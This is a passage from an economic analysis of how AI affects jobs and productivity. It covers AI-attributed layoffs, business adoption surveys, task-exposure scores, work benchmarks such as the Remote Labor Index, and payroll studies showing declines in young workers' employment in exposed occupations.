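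A price rise can look like higher productivity. If the company charges 10 per cent more and its sales volume and costs stay the same, revenue per employee rises by 10 per cent and the labour share falls to 63 per cent. The number of claims, customers or contracts per employee would stay the same, showing that employees were not handling more work.

Many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, so the choice of starting year can decide the result. For example, a company might have 100 employees in 2019, 150 in 2022 and 120 in 2026, while its revenue goes from 100 to 120 to 130. Its revenue per employee has risen by 35 per cent since 2022 but by only 8 per cent since 2019. Starting from 2019 removes most of the distortion. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* similarly points out that the occupations most exposed to AI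 may also differ from others in how much employers overhired, how easily people can work remotely and how much tariffs affect them.

### Layoffs that companies credit to AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Goldman estimated in June, using its own model, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, net of jobs gained.

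The count can also be too high, because it depends on the reasons executives give, and they may prefer to credit AI rather than admit to weak sales or past overhiring. It also varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts credited to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. This 97 per cent fall does not reflect an equal fall in the ability of AI systems to replace staff, and a few large announcements can dominate a month.

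Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. Lichtenberg reports that worldwide corporate investment in AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. If a software company dismisses 1,000 people to help pay for a data centre and stops doing their work, it has moved money from labour to capital without automating anything.

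An analyst can test an executive's explanation by checking the company's output and its spending on AI for its own use, as they would for a whole industry. If AI replaced 200 claims handlers at an insurer, the company's claims backlog and spending on contractors should also not have grown. If the insurer advertises similar jobs six months later, AI probably could not do the work well enough.

### How many businesses use AI

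The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The latest rate is 25.0 per cent, according to Lichtenberg, and it is likely to rise further, since 28.2 per cent expect to be using AI within six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives earlier rates of 3.7 per cent in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025, but these are not comparable with the latest figure because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18 per cent.

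The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, points out that the new question still mentions the old name, which should limit confusion, but a small change in the reported rate of AI use since October could come from the wording. Before the rewording, about 41 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

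The rate of AI use is higher when businesses are weighted by number of employees, because large businesses use AI more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

Other sources give much higher rates. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's payment data paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), though Ramp's customers are more likely than most businesses to be technology firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of the executives' firms used AI. In McKinsey's survey, the figure was nearly nine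 in ten.

The Census figure best describes the typical American business, while the employment-weighted version is better for estimating how much work AI could affect. Neither measures automation, because an insurer that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts as much as one that has automated its claims department.

### Effects on jobs, productivity and profit

Most businesses that use AI report little effect on employment. In the latest Census supplement, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced their total employment in the past six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

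McKinsey's respondents reported larger effects. Among those whose organisations used AI, 14 per cent said it had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year, less than half of the 32 per cent who had predicted this in 2025. For the coming year, 39 per cent expect a reduction. Only 37 per cent credited AI with any increase in operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. Time saved by an employee adds to profit only if the company sells more or spends less. The 37 per cent figure also counts respondents who reported any increase, so it would stay the same even if the gains at their companies had doubled.

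Employment seems to depend more on how a business uses AI than on whether it uses it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it to augment tasks. Employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into business functions such as marketing, but not where only individual workers used it for writing or searching, once the researchers accounted for the firm's other uses. One possible explanation is that building AI into a function automates tasks, while individual use mostly augments them. Another is that firms that were already shrinking were keener to reorganise around AI.

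*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) looks for these effects in company accounts. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies worldwide for statements that the company was deploying AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had not adopted AI, and compared how the two groups' growth changed.

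| Effect of adoption (percentage points) | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Annual employment growth | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Annual revenue growth | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Annual growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Operating margin before depreciation | −0.4 | +2.2 |

The slowdown in employment growth after ChatGPT is statistically significant, but the rise in revenue per employee is only marginally so. The higher margin is less reliable, because adopters' margins had already begun to diverge from those of the matched companies before adoption. Rice and Guerrini interpret the results as a sign that AI has started to replace labour. But outsourcing would also reduce headcount and raise revenue per employee, and their results include no measure of purchased inputs that could rule it out.

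*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's payment data to Revelio's workforce records for 21,559 American firms to estimate how adopting AI affects employment. It counts a firm as an adopter if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compares adopters with firms that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff than the later adopters, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. The other adopters showed no significant change.

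Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, so the three economists compared them with later adopters. Even with this comparison, a start-up that has just raised money may begin hiring and paying for AI in the same month, and the hiring would look like an effect of AI. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, and all three economists work for the companies that supplied the data.

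The two studies can both be right, since one covers listed companies around the world and the other covers Ramp's customers, many of them young and growing. A company can also automate work while its headcount grows. If the example company doubled its revenue and purchases but increased its payroll by only 10 per cent, its labour share would fall from 71 to 39 per cent while it was still hiring.

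Among the largest American companies, the evidence of higher productivity is weak. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 on how deeply each company used AI. In 2025, 11 per cent had built it deeply into their business. Profit margins followed a J-curve, with an initial dip and higher margins at companies that used AI most deeply. Revenue per employee, which should rise if companies replace many of their staff with AI or contractors, had no significant relationship with AI use. The study is descriptive, so it can't show whether AI raised margins or whether profitable companies were quicker to adopt it.

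Few studies measure the labour share itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a study of listed Chinese companies, finds that a 10-point increase in AI intensity raises the labour share by 2.3 percentage points, or about 17 per cent of its average. That implies an average of about 13.5 per cent, which is far too low for a share of value added, so the study probably measures pay divided by revenue. In the worked example, this ratio falls from 50 to 30 per cent whether the company uses the AI service or the contractor, so it also cannot distinguish automation from outsourcing.

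## Scoring tasks by what AI can do and what it is used for

An insurer's accounts can show that its claims department costs less than it used to, but not which tasks the staff have stopped doing. Researchers who want that detail list the tasks in each job, rate each task's exposure to AI, weight the ratings and add them up. Some base the ratings on people's judgments of whether AI could speed up a task, some on tests of AI systems on paid work, and some on what people already use AI to do.

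### The task list and its weights

Most American studies take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 27.2, from 2023, covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For example, it lists cashing cheques as a task for casino cashiers and emailing customers to confirm their orders as one for online merchants. O*NET also has 2,087 broader activities that different jobs can share.

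Rating broad activities instead of individual tasks takes less work but can mislead. For example, the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers tasks done by both a cashier, who works face to face, and a merchant, who needs only a computer. A single rating will be wrong for one of them.

Researchers then average the ratings within each job. If they count every task equally, a chore that takes an hour a month matters as much as the main work. O*NET labels tasks as core or supplemental, and researchers often compromise by counting core tasks double. Hours would be a better weight, but O*NET doesn't record them, so an analyst needs a time survey or an employer's records. For a firm or a whole economy, it makes sense to weight each job by its total pay, because that is what employers spend on the work machines might take over.

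### Judged exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the best-known exposure scores. It counts a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. If this would take extra software built around the language model, the paper usually counts the task as half exposed.

The results depended heavily on how they treated that extra software, much of which nobody had built yet.

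| How tasks that need extra software count | Average exposure of tasks | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 15% | 3% |
| Half exposed | 31% | 19% |
| Fully exposed | 47% | 49% |

Eloundou and her colleagues called the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary. A task counts as unexposed if AI cuts the time it takes by 45 per cent. A task that AI can do alone also gets the same score as one that a person can do in half the time with AI's help, so the score can't separate automation from augmentation. Researchers therefore need payroll records to find out whether the number of exposed jobs falls.

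Another weakness was that the raters were mostly people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and few had worked in the jobs they were rating. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and agreed with the human raters 81 per cent of the time on whether a chatbot alone would be enough. They would have agreed on 75 per cent by chance, because GPT-4 and the humans each marked only about 15 per cent of tasks as exposed. The figures imply that GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks that people picked. The two agreed better when tasks that need extra software were also counted.

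Some individual scores look wrong. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed to language models, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Raters also had trouble scoring meetings and negotiations, where AI might help in theory but several people would have to change their habits first.

Exposure scores also go out of date. When the raters scored the tasks, the public could use GPT-3.5-generation models, and image handling counted only as extra software. Jobs that rely on science and critical thinking received low scores, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now markets Fable 5.2 for scientific research. An analyst who applies the 2023 scores to 2026 is using a forecast made before most current capabilities existed.

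### Tests on paid work

A test can replace the raters' guesses with evidence. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experts from the same fields then compared each model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, Gizmodo reported, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons on a set of 220 tasks.

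Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of the test. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June with a rating of 1932. The rating compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 would match a professional.

A 47.6 per cent rate of wins and ties does not mean that AI could take over 47.6 per cent of the work, because the employer would still have to find out which results were good enough. In practice, somebody also has to define the task and gather the material for it.

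*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

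When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. The latest score is 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, from a comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

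Part of the increase came from changes to the tests. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. By mid-2026 the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. The more generous set-up is better for predicting what a company could achieve today, but comparing its scores with the first ones overstates how much the models themselves improved.

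The automation rate also doesn't show whether using AI would save money. Suppose a client always tries Fable 5.2 first and hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. On the median project, a 41.3 per cent chance of avoiding a $200 bill is worth about $83, so the AI's attempt, including the client's time to check it, must cost less than that. On a project at the average price of about $633, the limit is about $260, if the AI succeeds equally often on expensive work. Clients could save more by using AI only for the types of project it usually gets right.

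The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude anything that requires talking to clients, so 41.3 per cent is not an estimate for all freelance work, let alone all knowledge work. Automating a cheap logo raises the rate as much as automating an expensive building model, because each project counts equally. Scale Labs also calculates the dollar value of the projects that each AI completes, which is closer to weighting tasks by pay.

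Human evaluators are expensive, but replacing them with an AI judge can badly inflate the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from human evaluators. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. Evaluators have to open the project files in professional software, which AI agents still did poorly. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator could see only by opening it. The AI judge still ranked the models mostly correctly, so it can track relative progress.

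The length of a task does not reliably predict whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate did not fall as the time a human needed rose. But in the January 2026 edition of its study of Claude usage, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The mix of work in each study may explain the difference, because longer coding tasks tend to be harder for AI. AI will therefore not necessarily take over a job's shortest tasks first.

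In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and concluded that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tried AI on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the models had to find the context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met about 65 per cent of the grading criteria. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

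Epoch is one small employer with demanding standards, so its results may not apply elsewhere, but they show why partial scores are hard to convert into hours. If a report meets two-thirds of the criteria, an employee might fix the rest in ten minutes or might have to start again.

### What people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic samples conversations, has software classify them, and matches them to O*NET tasks. The January edition found that people used Claude for over 3,000 tasks, roughly a sixth of the O*NET list. The ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of use.

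A task can therefore count as "used" after very few conversations, even if nearly all workers who do it still do it without AI. To partly correct for this, Anthropic calculated how much of each job Claude can perform, weighting tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. Data-entry keyers and database architects scored high on this measure.

Anthropic separates automation from augmentation by how the user interacts with Claude. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document", or mainly passes feedback on a result back to Claude. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user and Claude work on the task together. The latest overall figures are for February 2026, when augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on the Claude.ai website and app, according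 to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Three months earlier it was 52 per cent.

The automated share of Claude use depends on which customers Anthropic counts. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up about half of use on Claude.ai but 77 per cent among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The business figure later fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

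The automation share also depends on which product people use. In the June edition, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. If people move from the chat and office products to Claude Code, the automation share will rise even if they write the same posts.

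An automated conversation does not necessarily replace anyone's work. A request to translate a document counts as automated even if nobody would have paid for the translation. An augmented conversation can also replace someone's work, as when a lawyer discusses a draft contract with Claude instead of with a junior colleague. Many conversations have nothing to do with jobs. In Anthropic's chat and office products, about 35 per cent of conversations are personal on weekdays, and just under half at weekends.

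Because Anthropic links conversations to tasks, it can credit use to the wrong occupation. If a manager asks Claude to write a database query, the conversation counts towards a database job. Managers make up 23 per cent of respondents to its April survey, but management tasks account for only 4 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic's customers also differ from other workers. Around 30 per cent of the survey's respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees. Data on Claude alone omit work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini, so a low score for an occupation may only mean that its workers prefer another company's product.

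In the survey, about 9,700 users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. For most occupations, their estimates fall between the observed-use score and the theoretical exposure score. These estimates are a useful check because workers know their own jobs better than outside raters do. However, Anthropic surveyed regular Claude users, and those who delegate more to Claude also think it can do more. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked the necessary judgement.

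### One job, three scores

Suppose a claims handler works 40 hours a week on five tasks. AI now summarises two-thirds of the claim files without help. It also drafts letters, which the handler edits, so letters take two hours instead of four.

| Task | Hours before AI | Judged exposure | Seen in usage data | Hours automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise claim files | 6 | 1 | Yes | 4 |
| Write to claimants | 4 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
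| Check claims against policies | 8 | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Negotiate settlements | 12 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Inspect damage | 10 | 0 | No | 0 |

If every task counts equally, exposure is 2.5 out of 5, or 50 per cent. Observed use is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. But AI has automated only 4 of the 40 hours, or 10 per cent. The two hours saved on letters count as augmentation.

Weighting by hours lowers exposure to 35 per cent and observed use to 25 per cent, since the handler spends more than half the week on negotiations and inspections. To score a whole claims office, an analyst would also weight each job by its total pay. If eight handlers earn $50,000 each and two managers with an exposure of 20 per cent earn $100,000 each, the office's exposure is 30 per cent.

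Those weights should come from before the automation. If the analyst surveys the handler again afterwards, the same five tasks take 34 hours, and measured exposure falls from 35 per cent to 24. The job would appear less exposed because AI had already taken over some of the exposed work.

The table also assumes that the five tasks are separate. A handler who used to read every file may have noticed details that helped in negotiations. If AI writes the summaries, the handler may need to reread the difficult files before negotiating, which will use up some of the four hours saved. Eloundou and her colleagues warn that if jobs do not really divide into tasks, their analysis largely fails. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganising roles around AI. A task-by-task score would not predict this,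 which also suggests that dividing jobs into tasks can be misleading.

New work can fill the hours that AI frees. If the handler spends the six free hours checking AI summaries for mistakes, the old task list still shows 10 per cent of hours automated, but the office needs as many handlers as before. O*NET's 2023 list could hardly have included such work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at the company, where staff increasingly do "meta-work" such as monitoring AI agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A task list that leaves out this checking will overstate how much labour AI saves, and a list for AI research needs particular care.

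### From task scores to productivity

Economists can turn task scores into an estimate of how much AI raises productivity:

productivity gain ≈ cost share of affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The claims office spends $600,000 on wages and $200,000 on purchased inputs. Summaries and letters take up a quarter of the handlers' time, which costs $100,000, or 12.5 per cent of the office's $800,000 in costs. AI saves 60 per cent of that time, worth $60,000, and costs $12,000. The net saving is $48,000, or 48 per cent of the tasks' original cost.

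productivity gain = 12.5% × 48% = 6%

If the analyst used exposure instead, the affected tasks would cost $180,000 and the estimated gain would be 10.8 per cent. This mistake is easy to make because exposure scores are public and records of hours saved usually are not.

Applying a cut-off to whole jobs can cause larger errors. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. If activities are weighted equally, the claims handlers just reach that level and their entire $400,000 payroll counts as exposed, but none of it does if activities are weighted by hours.

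The formula assumes that the office pays for fewer hours or handles more claims. For a whole economy, it assumes that people who lose work find something equally productive to do. On that assumption, the gain would be at least a third if AI did all cognitive work for free. Jones and Tonetti's calculation, which leaves out the new work these people find, gives slightly under a fifth.

Daron Acemoglu used the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast AI's effect on the American economy over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that he used Eloundou and her colleagues' scores to estimate that about 20 per cent of tasks were exposed, and another study to estimate that automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of the economy. He forecast a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, which implies an average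 cost saving of about 14 per cent on those tasks. MIT Sloan puts the corresponding rise in GDP at about 1 per cent.

This forecast was reasonable given the evidence in early 2024, but at least two of its inputs now look too low. The exposure scores came from raters who knew much weaker models. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, and AI prices have since fallen steeply, so more tasks are now cost-effective to automate. The average saving is harder to update. It should be higher because AI agents can now complete some tasks that earlier systems only helped with, but most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had not yet seen any effect on productivity.

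The formula multiplies these three inputs together, so doubling all of them would increase the gain eightfold, to about 5 per cent over ten years. That is still only about half a percentage point a year, so even much higher task scores do not produce explosive growth in this formula.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the forecast leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. This is a fair criticism of the formula, which counts only savings on tasks that people already do. If AI helped discover a new drug, for example, the formula would not count the drug's value.

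Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* is a more recent model that includes new tasks as well as those that AI automates or augments. Readers enter their own assumptions about how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it by 2030. In scenarios where growth is up to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers' pay and job prospects worsen. The results vary so widely because the model calculates the consequences of each assumption without establishing which one is right.

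## Checking task scores against payroll records

An exposure score predicts which jobs AI could change, and payroll records are one way to test that prediction. If AI is taking over exposed work, employers should need fewer people in exposed jobs than they otherwise would. American records show such a shortfall in exposed jobs among workers in their early twenties but not among older workers, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

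### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

Employment in an exposed job can fall simply because the economy is weak. Researchers therefore compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, and in one line the regression is:

log(employment) = occupation's usual level + that month's change in all occupations + β × exposed × after

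"Exposed" is 1 for occupations with high scores and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 for months after the release. Suppose exposed employment falls from 100,000 to 95,000 while employment in the other occupations rises from 100,000 to 105,000. Then β is log(95/105), or −0.10, so exposed employment is about 10 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations.

Some studies also control for each firm's own shocks. For example, suppose an insurer and a hospital each have 100 employees, with 80 of the insurer's staff but only 20 of the hospital's in exposed jobs. The insurer loses a contract and cuts every kind of job by 10 per cent, while the hospital expands every kind by 10 per cent. Total exposed employment falls from 100 to 94 and other employment rises from 100 to 106, even though exposed jobs did no worse than others at either employer. Adding a separate term for each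 firm in each month removes this false effect by comparing only jobs within the same firm. It does not remove shocks that hit an occupation at every firm, and it misses any effect of AI that shrinks a firm's whole workforce evenly.

The comparison is valid only if employment in the two groups would have moved together without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. If employment in exposed jobs was already falling by 3 per cent a year relative to the rest, a gap of 9 per cent after three years is what the earlier trend would have produced, so it is not evidence of an effect from AI.

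### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The economists divide occupations into fifths by their exposure scores, which come from Eloundou and her colleagues.

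Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

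The 19 per cent measures a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the number of jobs lost. When a young person becomes a care worker instead of an office clerk, employment falls in the more exposed group and rises in the less exposed one, and both changes widen the gap. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for about two-thirds of the loss in exposed ones, and total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent.

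Earlier versions of the study gave a relative decline of 13 per cent and then 16 per cent, both after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The August 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison without those controls. That comparison gave 15 per cent for July 2025, so the gap has since widened by 4 points, not the 6 implied by starting from 13 per cent. Estimates with firm controls still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples. They also changed more than the simpler comparison when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing. The evidence for a decline within firms is therefore weaker than the evidence for the headline figure.

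Fewer young people entered exposed jobs, but the rate at which they left did not rise. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The longer history, from firms with records since 2018, is harder to interpret. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and was back at its earlier level by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level. Their argument is good, but the decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. Either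 AI began causing the decline just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding, or something else contributed to it throughout.

The strongest sign that AI was involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated use. The effect shrinks with age. Augmented use had no significant effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. Interest rates or a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. However, automated conversations do not always replace paid work.

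ADP's clients also tend to be larger than other employers, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where a change in the survey's population weights accounts for some of the discrepancy. The ADP result therefore looks sound for private-sector offices, but it doesn't justify applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole economy.

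### Government records and earlier recessions

Employers' records held by the government show a clearer effect than the household survey. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026), an economist at the Census Bureau, uses employment and hiring totals for each industry in each state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. This is probably the strongest evidence of a decline, because it doesn't depend on one payroll company's clients. But the records don't include occupations, so Tucker has to assign the same exposure to an insurer's receptionists and its actuaries.

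Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after the release, which is surprisingly early if AI was doing the work. Even ten months later, the Census Bureau found that fewer than 4 per cent of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, but the drop could also have had a cause that began before the release.

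Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the same records to ask whether such a decline is unusual. They compare young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. The figures below cover 21 states from a base year ending in the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2025. The last figure follows from the other three and the overall estimate.

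| Change in employment | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Exposed employment fell by 20 per cent relative to other employment among the young, and by 5 per cent among the older group. The ratio of exposed to other employment therefore fell by about 16 per cent among the young relative to the older group. Economists call this comparison a triple difference, and it removes the effect of anything that changed employment in exposed industries by the same proportion at all ages.

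When Meng and Chen applied the same exposure scores to earlier periods, they found similar declines of about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after that of 2008–2009. Language models did not exist in either period, so young people in office industries apparently lose out when employers cut back even without them. Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell in both earlier periods but rose slightly in the recent one. That difference is consistent with AI replacing junior work, but the estimate for older workers is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

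Their results from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, depend on the method. The national totals show a relative decline of 12 per cent up to September 2026. When every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the decline shrinks to 2 per cent and is no longer statistically significant.

Young people who never enter an exposed occupation don't appear in that occupation's records, so it helps to follow graduates instead. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Pay in the ADP data can still be stable, because a computing graduate who ends up working in a shop earns less without changing the average pay of programmers.

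### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

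The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs comes from extending an old trend by about seven years, so it is very sensitive to the trend's slope. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, perhaps because the population is ageing, the projection would reach only about 32.2 million. The estimate of missing jobs would then shrink by more than three-quarters. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

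Their data on job postings are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so industries that expanded most in those years would show a decline for that reason alone.

RAISE US also has backers with a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners.

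### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) observe whether employers use AI, which exposure studies do not. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in eleven highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

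Humlum and Vestergaard's regression replaces exposure to AI with chatbot use and compares people within the same occupation. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than non-users in workplaces without encouragement. In the payroll records, the whole difference existed before ChatGPT, so an analyst without the earlier data could have mistaken it for an effect of AI. After accounting for it, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings or hours and can rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result also holds for people who use chatbots daily or say they save more than an hour a day.

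That comparison covers only people who still had a job in one of the eleven occupations in mid-2024, so it would miss anyone AI had already pushed out. The two economists therefore also compare workplaces. They find that early-career employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or hiring relative to those that didn't, even for early-career workers.

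The method could detect change. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more than non-users in newly entered occupations, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, but they were too few to raise average pay.

### Why the results differ

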